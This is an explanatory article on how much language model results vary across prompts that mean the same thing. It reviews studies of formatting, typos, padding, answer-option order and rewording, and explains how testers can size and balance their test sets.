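# How much language model behavior varies between prompts that mean the same, and how many prompts a test needs

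## What counts as the same prompt, and what a test cell is

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's responses when the prompt changes in form but keeps its meaning, such as when a colon becomes a dash, two answer options trade places, or a sentence is reworded. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured it in GPT-3.5 and several open models of the time. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also found it in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

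Anyone who tests a model before deploying it uses particular prompts, but users will write different ones. If changing a separator can turn a right answer into a wrong one, the result on a single prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts, and the tester has to find out how many prompts are enough.

### Equivalent prompts

Two prompts are semantically equivalent when they ask for the same thing and have the same correct or acceptable answers. Romanou and colleagues use a version of this definition that a tester can check case by case: a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt loses nothing that a reader needs to answer it. Take this prompt:

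> Question: Returns are free for 30 days after delivery. The parcel came 12 days ago. How many days are left? (A) 12 (B) 18 (C) 30

The answer is 18. A tester can change the format by writing "QUESTION" in capitals or labeling the options I, II and III, and can change the spacing by putting each option on its own line. Reordering the options to 30, 12, 18 moves the correct letter from B to C, but the answer stays the same. The tester can also change the wording: "You can send a parcel back at no cost within 30 days of delivery. Yours arrived 12 days ago. How long do you still have?" Each of these versions is a variant. A rewording that dropped "of delivery" would fail the check, because the reader would no longer know which day to count from.

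The template is the fixed text and layout around the question, such as the word "Question", the colon, and the brackets around the letters. A tester inserts each test question into the same template, so one change to the template alters every prompt in the test.

Sclar and colleagues ensured equivalence in advance by writing a grammar in which a format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separators, spaces, capitals and style of the option labels, but it never replaces a descriptor with another word, so the formats it generates should all mean the same. Rewording and typos can change the meaning, so somebody has to check the results. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check the four kinds of change most likely to damage a question (typos, merged words, split words, and the deletion of small words such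 as "of"), judging 35 examples of each kind on each of six benchmarks. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 examples and found five that had lost something essential. The failures included breaking up a phrase such as "greater than" and removing the small word that related two quantities.

Five in 2,400 is reassuring for exam questions with one right answer, but equivalence is doubtful in other places. A typo that produces "delivrey" is harmless, while one that turns 12 into 21 changes the answer to 9. Even when the answer stays the same, a drop in score on a prompt full of typos partly reflects how well the model reads damaged text. The default setting of *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of getting a typo.

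It is harder to decide whether a change in tone preserves meaning. Romanou and colleagues count an added emotional phrase as meaning-preserving, which is right for a physics question. A customer who writes that she is in tears about her parcel still has 18 days, but a shop may also want its assistant to respond to her distress, which changes the acceptable answers. Hypothetical framing can have the same effect. "Suppose a parcel came 12 days ago" doesn't change the arithmetic, but reasonable testers will disagree about whether "Suppose someone wanted to get into another customer's account" calls for the same refusal as the direct request. Testers can settle such cases by writing down the acceptable responses to both prompts before running anything, and counting the prompts as variants only if the lists match.

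### Attributes, levels and cells

Suppose a company is testing a customer support assistant before release. Its testers pick three features of a conversation that might affect how well the assistant does: the customer's mood, the topic and the language. Each feature is called an attribute, and its possible values are called levels. The moods are calm, annoyed and distressed, the topics are refunds, deliveries, passwords and invoices, and the languages are English, Spanish and Hindi. A cell combines one level from each attribute, such as a distressed customer who writes in Spanish about a refund. Three moods, four topics and three languages make 36 cells.

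To test a cell, the tester needs scenarios, which supply the concrete content. In one scenario, a woman's wedding shoes came in the wrong size, the wedding is on Saturday, and the period for free returns ended yesterday. The same cell can hold any number of other scenarios, such as one about a student whom the shop charged twice for a laptop. A scenario written out in one variant is an instance, which is one concrete test prompt. A run is one response of the model to one instance. With five scenarios per cell, four variants of each scenario and three runs of each instance, the company would have to collect and grade 2,160 responses, say as pass or fail against its refund rules. A cell's result is the share of its responses that pass.

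The testers have declared mood an attribute, so changing a prompt's mood, which earlier was only doubtfully a change of form, now moves the prompt into another cell. Changing the separator leaves it in the same cell, with the same scenario.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) builds a test space of this kind for programs that classify images and texts. Its attributes are kinds of disturbance to the input, such as blur and brightness, and its levels are degrees of severity. Three disturbances with six levels each give 216 combinations. A combination's score is the share of all test inputs that the program still classifies correctly, and a single score can take thousands of model runs. Testing fewer combinations is possible with covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that together include every pair of levels from any two attributes, but covering arrays don't determine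 how many instances each combination needs.

### One test per class

Testers of ordinary software often test each cell only once. The justification is equivalence partitioning, a technique described in ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a foundation course for professional software testers. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should process in the same way. If one member exposes a defect, any other member of its class should too, so one test per class is enough. When inputs have several attributes, the simplest coverage rule in the syllabus requires only that every level of each attribute occur in at least one test, in any combination. Four well-chosen conversations would give the support assistant full coverage under that rule.

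The reasoning has a basis in how such programs work. A returns page that checks whether at most 30 days have passed runs the same branch of code for 3, 12 and 29, so a test with 12 covers the other two. But the reasoning can fail even for such programs. In an ISTQB example, a programmer writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10", so a test with 10 passes and a test with 9 fails, although both numbers belong to one class. TMAP's *Equivalence partitioning*, a page from a testing handbook, calls the principle a useful assumption.

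A language model has no separate branch for distressed customers and instead uses the whole prompt, separators included, to calculate a score for every possible next token. Changing a separator shifts those scores, sometimes too little to matter and sometimes enough to change the response, so two instances of one cell may or may not get the same result. Testers define the class "distressed, refund, Spanish", but they have to measure whether the model behaves uniformly across it. The relevant measure is the within-level variance, the variance of results among instances that share a level or cell. When it is close to zero, the rule from ordinary software applies and one instance is enough, but when it is large, one instance may not represent the others.

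### Measures of variation

Researchers summarize this variation in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same data. In the made-up table below, model A answers five questions in ten variants each, where 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. The last column gives model B's score on the same prompts.

| Variant | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
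| V1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| V2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| V3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| V4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| V5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| V6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| V7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| V8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| V9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| V10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 60% |

The mean score of A over the ten variants is 70%. The spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the best score minus the worst, is 100 − 40 = 60 points. Adding variants can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so spreads over ten formats and over three hundred are not comparable. Sclar and colleagues therefore treat their ten-format figures as lower bounds.

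The standard deviation uses all ten scores and has no such built-in growth. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4,200. Dividing by nine (one less than the number of variants) and taking the square root gives 21.6 points. This is roughly how far from the mean a tester should expect a randomly picked variant to score.

A answers four of the five questions correctly with some variants and incorrectly with others, so the share of questions whose result flips is 80%. Results can flip even between variants with equal scores. A scores 60% with both V2 and V9, but it gets Q3 right and Q4 wrong with V2, and the reverse with V9.

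The worst case is commonly measured in two ways. The first is the lowest score of any variant, which here is 40%. Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the original prompt's score to this lowest score, which would be 40 points in this example if V1 is the original. The second, stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every variant. Here that is true only of Q1, so the score is 20%.

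Finally, the order of the two models can change. A is ahead of B with V1. Of the other nine variants, B is ahead with four and tied with one, so switching from V1 to another variant at random would reverse the ranking with probability 4/9. Sclar and colleagues compute this kind of probability for pairs of models, counting a reversal only when the gap between the models reaches a minimum size with both prompts. For more than two models, Romanou and colleagues use a rank correlation, which is 1 when changing the prompt doesn't change the order.

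With only five questions, each answer moves a score by 20 points. With a thousand questions, flips in opposite directions would largely cancel out in the total, provided that flips on different questions were unrelated. The spread in scores would then shrink, even if the same share of questions flipped.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Each 1 or 0 in the table stands for one run, and a second run of the same instance may come out differently. The usual reason is sampling. At every step the model assigns a score z to each token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

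p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

It then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability that the agent looks up the order is 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. The probability of a denial rises from 0.1% at 0.5 to 8% at 2. Each token drawn joins the text from which the model computes the next one, so a single different draw can change the rest of the response.

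At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often produces different responses, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of additions can therefore change the result. Horace He and colleagues at the AI laboratory Thinking Machines give an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if the two large numbers cancel first, it returns 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. A server processes prompts from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. According to the passage from He's post that Willison (2025) quotes, the main reason responses differ is that the load on the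 server varies, which changes the batch size.

The instances most at risk are those with token probabilities well away from 0 and 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of processor and batch sizes, and found negligible differences near 0 or 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect on a whole test can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. Routines that add in the same order for every batch size remove the effect, but a tester who rents a model over the internet can rarely install them.

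Not every difference between runs counts. In a multiple-choice test the answer is one letter, so it is trivial to check whether two runs agree, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out. But two replies to the woman with the wedding shoes may both pass even if they have hardly a sentence in common.

Run-to-run differences also affect any comparison of variants. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat the variation they found within a question as an upper bound on what the changes of form caused. Rerunning an unchanged instance shows how much of the variation is chance. If V4 scored 40% on one run through the five questions and 80% on the next, the difference between its score and V3's would be poor evidence about the format.

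## Experiments that change formatting, spacing and the order of options

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues released FormatSpread, a tool that uses their grammar to generate equivalent prompt formats and then searches for the best and worst ones. The models they tested are out of date, but their results can serve as a baseline because other researchers have since made the same kinds of changes to prompts for newer models.

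### Generating formats and searching them

The grammar picks values from lists that reflect how people write prompts. There are four ways to capitalize a descriptor, six ways to number the answer options (1, A, a and three kinds of Roman numeral), and further lists of separators and of spacing between fields. A few rules exclude formats that nobody would write. For instance, a line break may follow a descriptor only if line breaks also separate the fields. Other rules keep the prompt coherent. Two separators that are the same in the original format have to change together, and when the labels A and B become I and II, they have to change in the instruction too. Sclar and colleagues checked that the grammar could produce the formats of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions.

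A single task can have hundreds of such formats. Testing 320 of them on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 model runs, which is a lot if the tester only wants to know the highest and lowest scores. FormatSpread uses fewer runs by treating the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") wants to find the one that pays best without playing each a thousand times.

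For each format, the software keeps a probability distribution over the format's accuracy on all the questions. In every round it draws one random value from each distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, runs the model on 20 new questions in that format, and updates the distribution. This is called Thompson sampling. If the original format scores 60%, every format starts with the distribution Beta(7.5, 5), a curve between 0 and 1 with its mean at 7.5/12.5 = 60%. If the model then gets 9 of the first 20 questions right in some format, that format's distribution becomes Beta(16.5, 16), with a mean of 51%, and the software will pick it less often. Promising formats get more questions, so their estimates become more precise. The software uses half of its budget to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, starting the second search with the counts of right and wrong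 answers from the first.

With 51,200 runs, about a sixth of the full number, this method came within one point of the true spread over 320 formats. Dividing the same number of runs equally gives each format only 160 questions, so chance has more effect on which formats look best and worst, and the result was within four points. The method is not useful for estimating the average over formats, because it uses most of its runs on the best and worst ones.

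### Format effects in the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks that have a fixed set of possible answers, such as deciding which kind of stereotype a passage contains. The prompts included one or five solved examples in the same format as the question. Most of the models were open, which means anyone can download them: Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two versions of Falcon-7B.

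The median spread over ten random formats per task was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and several had spreads above 70 points. The paper's abstract reports a maximum of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but a wider search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points on one task for LLaMA-2-70B. The median task in that search had a spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5.

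The standard deviations were much smaller than the spreads. Sclar and colleagues ran 30 tasks in 500 formats each, and the median standard deviation was about 4 points.

A single character can account for most of a large spread in accuracy. In the stereotype task, accuracy was 4% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 83% when a space replaced the colon. Those scores took the model's answer to be whichever allowed answer it assigned the highest probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the model's written response began with the right answer, accuracy was 61% with the colon and 33% with the space. So at least some of the apparent effect of the format depends on how the tester scores the responses.

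In one analysis, Sclar and colleagues tested whether a tester could predict which formats will do badly. They compared the accuracy distributions for different values of one feature, such as two separators. The separator after the descriptor and the numbering style had the clearest effects, but even for the separator, the distributions differed clearly in only 22% of tasks. Capitalization almost never predicted accuracy by itself, although a single change in capitalization sometimes moved accuracy by ten points.

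They then took chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and measured how often accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the chain. This happened in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the one third expected if accuracy varied at random. Similar formats therefore don't reliably produce similar accuracy, and a tester who has tried two formats can't infer the accuracy of one that lies between them.

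A format that works well for one model may work badly for another. If one format beats a second on LLaMA-2-7B, the chance that it also does so on LLaMA-2-13B is 57%, compared with 50% by chance alone. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure is only 61%. Comparing two models in a single shared format is therefore risky, since the format may suit one of them better. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, switching to another format reversed their order by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so a significance test on either format alone would not have revealed the problem.

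### Formatting in newer models

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) made the same kinds of change in 52 tasks from the same collection, mainly to find out which methods make small open models less sensitive to such changes. They also ran ten of the tasks on two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The table gives averages over these ten tasks, in percentage points, with two of the small models for comparison.

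| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation over formats | Spread over formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The small models are three to six times as sensitive as the two large ones. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4.1 is hardly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, and DeepSeek V3 is more accurate than GPT-4.1 but also more sensitive. On individual tasks, the spreads for both large models still reached 8 to 10 points.

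In every row, the spread over ten formats is about three times the standard deviation, close to the 3.1 expected if scores follow a bell curve. For 320 formats, the expected spread would be 5.8 standard deviations. This allows a rough comparison of studies that used different numbers of formats. Sclar and colleagues found a mean spread of 11.0 points for GPT-3.5 over 320 formats, which corresponds to about 6 points over ten. GPT-4.1's 3.2 points is roughly half of that, although the tasks only partly overlapped and the scores of real formats may not follow a bell curve.

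A spread of 3 points is small enough that it might be due to chance. Suppose that the format had no effect, and that the model had a 50% chance of answering some of a task's 1,000 questions correctly on each run. A standard deviation of one point (ten questions) would require 400 such questions, because √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. That many would be surprising, so formatting probably still had some effect on GPT-4.1, but only repeated runs of an unchanged prompt could confirm it.

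Batch calibration was the most successful remedy on the small models. It averages the probability the model gives each answer over a batch of questions, then corrects for answers the model favors overall. This significantly reduced the spread in six of eight models and raised accuracy in all eight. The correction assumes that each answer is correct about equally often, and it did badly when Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions. Extra training on prompts in many formats raised accuracy but reduced the spread in only one of eight models.

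The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 each question in several formats and took the majority answer. This lowered the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. A company can use such a vote in its product if it is willing to run the model several times per answer. Using the vote only in tests would be a mistake, because the tests would then measure a steadier system than the one customers use.

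### Stray spaces, typos and padding

Changes to separators and labels leave the question itself intact. Real users also misspell words, paste in stray line breaks and hit the space bar too often, and Romanou and colleagues built *Brittlebench* to measure what that does. They ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Their changes to the prompts form four groups:

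- Word-level changes are typos, missing small words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of up to ten extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, which made little difference to most of the models.

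The next table gives each model's accuracy on the original prompts and the points it lost in the first three groups, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
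| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

The table shows the drop from the most harmful change in each group, so a typical change lowers scores less. Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces and 4.3 to typos, but only 0.2 to spaces around punctuation. Across the six word-level changes, it lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised Opus 4.5's score. The largest drop in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, came from just putting quotation marks around the text, and it is the source of the 21% in the paper's abstract.

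Romanou and colleagues conclude that the best commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. These conclusions are compatible when each kind of change is considered separately. Padding comes closest to a pure change of format. Averaged over its three versions, it did not lower the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but it lowered those of the open models by 3 to 10 points. At its worst, damage to the words themselves lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, with no clear advantage for the commercial models. For a tester of a strong current model, prompts that are hard to read are therefore a bigger concern than separators and blank lines.

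Whether such prompts still count as equivalent depends on the criterion. Romanou and colleagues used an answer-based criterion, which 99.8% of the judged word-level changes met. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a description of a software library with 68 text changes, used the stricter criterion that the altered text must still mean the same. His judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated all the formatting and padding changes as meeting it, but only 74% of the word-level ones. Tran's changes only partly overlap with those of Romanou and colleagues, and his percentages are rough because he had 313 pairs of texts for the whole library.

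Changing the spacing can also alter the task when the text is code. Romanou and colleagues tested two open models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Word-level changes reduced the models' success rates from 37% and 48% to below 2%, largely because the models copied the damaged spellings into their programs. The programs then failed to run, though their logic was often still right. On a benchmark of this kind, the score mostly measures whether the model repairs its input before using it.

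### What reasoning and chance contribute

GPT-5 ran in its minimal reasoning mode, which produces little or no intermediate thinking before the answer. Romanou and colleagues say that many test setups use this mode to save computation, and they regard the results as a lower bound on how well the model can do. Ten quite different changes, including spaces around punctuation, an added persona and a careful rewording, each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, while padding barely lowered it. These oddly similar losses suggest a common cause, but with only one run per condition, nobody can tell whether it lies in the model or in the way the test ran.

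It isn't clear that more reasoning would have made GPT-5 much steadier. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy from 93.0% to 90.6% when it reasoned step by step, and from 92.0% to 89.2% when it didn't. Reasoning raised accuracy on the unaltered prompts by 1 point but reduced the drop by only 0.4 points, from 2.8 to 2.4.

These drops are also smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points that Opus 4.5 lost to the same three changes in the main experiment. That may be because this analysis weighted every question equally, while the main one weighted every benchmark equally. This analysis also left out questions for which the software couldn't find an answer in the response. If damaged prompts lead to more such responses, part of the loss in the main experiment comes from the model failing to answer in the required form.

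The averages are also uncertain because the effects differ between benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by drawing new sets of six benchmarks at random from the original six, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for the worst word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the data don't show convincingly that GPT-5 is more sensitive. For padding, GPT-5's average loss is below one point, but its interval reaches 10.9.

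Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. In a preview of an unfinished study, Tran swapped easily confused words in science questions and left the answer options unchanged. The net effect on accuracy was close to zero for every model, but about fifty of each model's answers changed, with roughly as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In a cell with only five prompts, there may be no newly correct answers to offset the newly wrong ones.

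### Rankings and combined changes

When a change lowers only some models' scores, the ranking of the models can shift. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and the ranking differed in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as different even if only two models with almost equal scores trade places, so the rank correlations are a better measure of how far the models moved. With spaces around punctuation, the average correlation was 0.91. With typos it was 0.82, about what results when the first and second, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth models all trade places. With line breaks as padding it was 0.63, slightly worse than if the best of the six had dropped to fourth place.

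The rankings were steadier when the prompts included solved examples. Correlations were then 0.9 or higher for every word-level change, but still only 0.74 when the padding was quotation marks or line breaks. Padding still lowered scores when the prompts included solved examples. Qwen 3 8B's score fell by 16.5 points when quotation marks were added to prompts without examples, and by 27.3 points when they were added to prompts with examples.

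Real prompts can have several defects at once. In a case study with Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession and found that accuracy dropped by up to about 45%. One change rarely offset the other. The order also mattered, because splitting words and then adding typos, for example, produces a different text from doing the reverse. However, Qwen 3 8B is among the most sensitive models in the table, so pairs of changes might not hurt Opus 4.5 as badly. In two larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew, while extra spaces and line breaks at the edges of the prompt had small and irregular effects at any number.

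In a test suite, a variant with one small defect and a variant with many therefore shouldn't count as two samples of the same thing. If the testers of the support assistant want to include sloppy typing, they should decide how sloppily their customers type, and could make sloppiness an attribute with its own levels.

### Preferences for a place and for a letter

None of these experiments changed the order of the answer options, so they can't show how much GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 still depend on it. The evidence on order is older. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied it in 2024, and Gupta and colleagues reported that year that reordering the options can lower accuracy on MMLU. In *When Benchmarks Are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to a benchmark, such as reordering the options or changing how the answer is extracted, could move models by up to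 eight places in a ranking.

A model may favor the first option because of its place in the list or because of its letter, A. Reordering the options can't separate these two causes, since the first option is still labeled A, but changing the labels can. Suppose the parcel question has the options (A) 12, (B) 18 and (C) 30, and a model often picks 12. The tester keeps the numbers in order but reverses the letters, so the list becomes (C) 12, (B) 18, (A) 30. If the model now tends to pick 30, the letter is affecting its choice. If it still picks 12, the cause is either the first place or the number itself, and moving 12 to the end of the list will show which.

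Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that the letters labeling the options were the main cause of sensitivity to their order. The models they tested gave some letters a higher probability than others even before taking the options' content into account. The models also favored certain positions, but this preference was less regular and varied with the model and the task. A tester can estimate a stable preference for a letter and subtract it, but must measure a preference that changes from task to task again each time. Zheng and colleagues developed a method called PriDe that corrects for the letter preference without needing the correct answers and with little extra computation.

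These preferences may be weaker in the way people use models today. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that earlier studies of option order considered only the probabilities of the response's first token, the option letter. A model that writes a sentence may give a different answer from the one those probabilities suggest. The paper compared the two and concluded, in its subtitle, that models trained to follow instructions are more robust at choosing options than people think. The 2023 results may therefore be a poor description of current chatbots, also because the models tested are older.

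### Averaging out the order

Two options can be listed in 2 orders, three in 6, four in 24 and five in 120. If a tester runs all 24 orders of a four-option question, the average over them contains no error from the choice of order. A tester can't try every format or wording, so any set of them is a sample from a much larger number.

Running every question 24 times is expensive, and four runs are usually enough. In a cyclic rotation, the first option moves to the end and the others move up by one place, so the content of the options appears in these four orders while the letters A to D stay where they are:

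1. 1, 2, 3, 4
2. 2, 3, 4, 1
3. 3, 4, 1, 2
4. 4, 1, 2, 3

Each option now stands in each place exactly once. To see why that helps, suppose that the score a model gives to an option is the sum of two parts:

score = q(content) + b(place)

Here q is how well an option's content fits the question, and b is the bonus for a position, including the bonus for the letter at that position. Averaged over the four rotations, each option's score is q(content) plus the mean of the four values of b. That mean is the same for all options, so the option with the best content has the highest average score, however large the bonuses are.

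Most testers don't have access to such scores, so they average the results instead. For example, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks A on the rest would score 100% if the right answers were all at A, and 60% if they were all at B. The four rotations give 100%, 60%, 60% and 60%, with a mean of 70%. A model that could answer the same 60% but guessed at random on the rest would also score 60% + 40%/4 = 70%. Averaging removes the effect of where the right answers are, and the 40-point gap between the highest and lowest results still shows how strong the preference for A is.

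The sum above leaves out any effect of neighbors. An option may look better right after an absurd one, and in the rotations option 2 follows option 1 three times out of four, while option 3 never does. All 24 orders would balance this, but so would a better choice of four:

1. 1, 2, 4, 3
2. 2, 3, 1, 4
3. 3, 4, 2, 1
4. 4, 1, 3, 2

This set of orders also puts every option in every place once, and every option directly follows every other option exactly once. It requires no more prompts than the rotations. It balances only immediate neighbors, so a model that reacts to more complicated features of the list could still give a different average over all 24 orders.

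If four runs per question are too many, the tester can use each of the four orders for a random quarter of the questions. Each question then needs only one run, and no answer position has an advantage in the average for the whole test, but the tester no longer learns which answers depend on the order. None of these designs removes the chance differences between repeated runs. They also require options that can be reordered freely, whereas "none of the above" has to stay last and the letters in "both A and B" have to be updated when the options move.

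A support assistant rarely has to answer multiple-choice questions, but its tests can include other lists whose order shouldn't matter. For example, if the testers use a second model to judge which of two replies is better, that model may tend to pick whichever comes first. The testers can run both orders and count a reply as better only if the model picks it both times.

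## Experiments that reword the prompt

The grammar of Sclar and colleagues never replaces a word, so it can't show how a model reacts when a customer writes "send back" instead of "return". Researchers who study wording use two designs. Some reword the instruction shared by all the questions in a test, such as "Choose the correct answer", and score each version on the whole test. Others reword each question separately, so the third version of one question doesn't correspond to the third version of another.

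### Early studies and the worst prompt

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded shared instructions in *State of What Art?* (2024). According to Sadrieh's summary in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they evaluated over 6.5 million instances with 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao and colleagues took requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended tasks for chatbots, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and reviewed the paraphrases by hand. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% on the worst prompts and about 55% on the best, a difference of 45.48 points. Larger models were no steadier. The standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70-billion one.

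The 9.38% comes from picking the worst paraphrase of each request separately, not from one bad prompt, since each request has its own paraphrases. In the made-up table of model A's answers, picking the worst variant for each question lowers the worst score from 40% to 20%, while picking the best for each still gives 100%, so the gap between best and worst grows from 60 points to 80. Sadrieh shows that picking per question can never make the gap smaller, and that it makes the gap larger whenever different questions go wrong with different variants. This was common in Sadrieh's experiments with four models, where one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question.

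Chance also widens the gap. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each prompt, whatever the wording. With ten paraphrases per request, the worst-prompt score, which requires all ten to pass, would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The best-prompt score, which requires only one to pass, would be almost 100%, although no wording is better than another. Ten runs of an unchanged prompt would give the same two scores, so a tester needs such runs for comparison. A customer who writes one message still has an 80% chance of a good reply. The worst-prompt score is useful when a single failure under any wording is unacceptable, but it falls with every paraphrase the tester adds.

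### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. For one version of each test, Llama 3.3 70B was told to replace words with synonyms but keep the meaning and the technical terms. For the other, a grammar program found sentences that allow a standard change of structure, such as active to passive, and Llama restructured them without changing the vocabulary.

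The tests were MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, the model copies the answer from a Wikipedia passage. In AMEGA, it writes free-form answers about clinical cases, and a second model grades them against guidelines. The table gives average losses and the rank correlation between the original and the reworded test.

| Test | Loss from synonyms | Loss from restructuring | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, restructuring |
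|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

This correlation, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a value of 0.87 means about 16 pairs reversed order, and 0.98 means two or three did. On SQuAD, restructuring moved one model, GPT-OSS-120b, from 14th place to 9th.

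Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar, but one of their own examples gives reason to doubt this. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities" and changes another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychologist could still work out that the answer is D, but the question no longer tests whether the model knows the theory's name. Kostić and colleagues describe no human check of the rewrites, so the share of questions with this problem is unknown.

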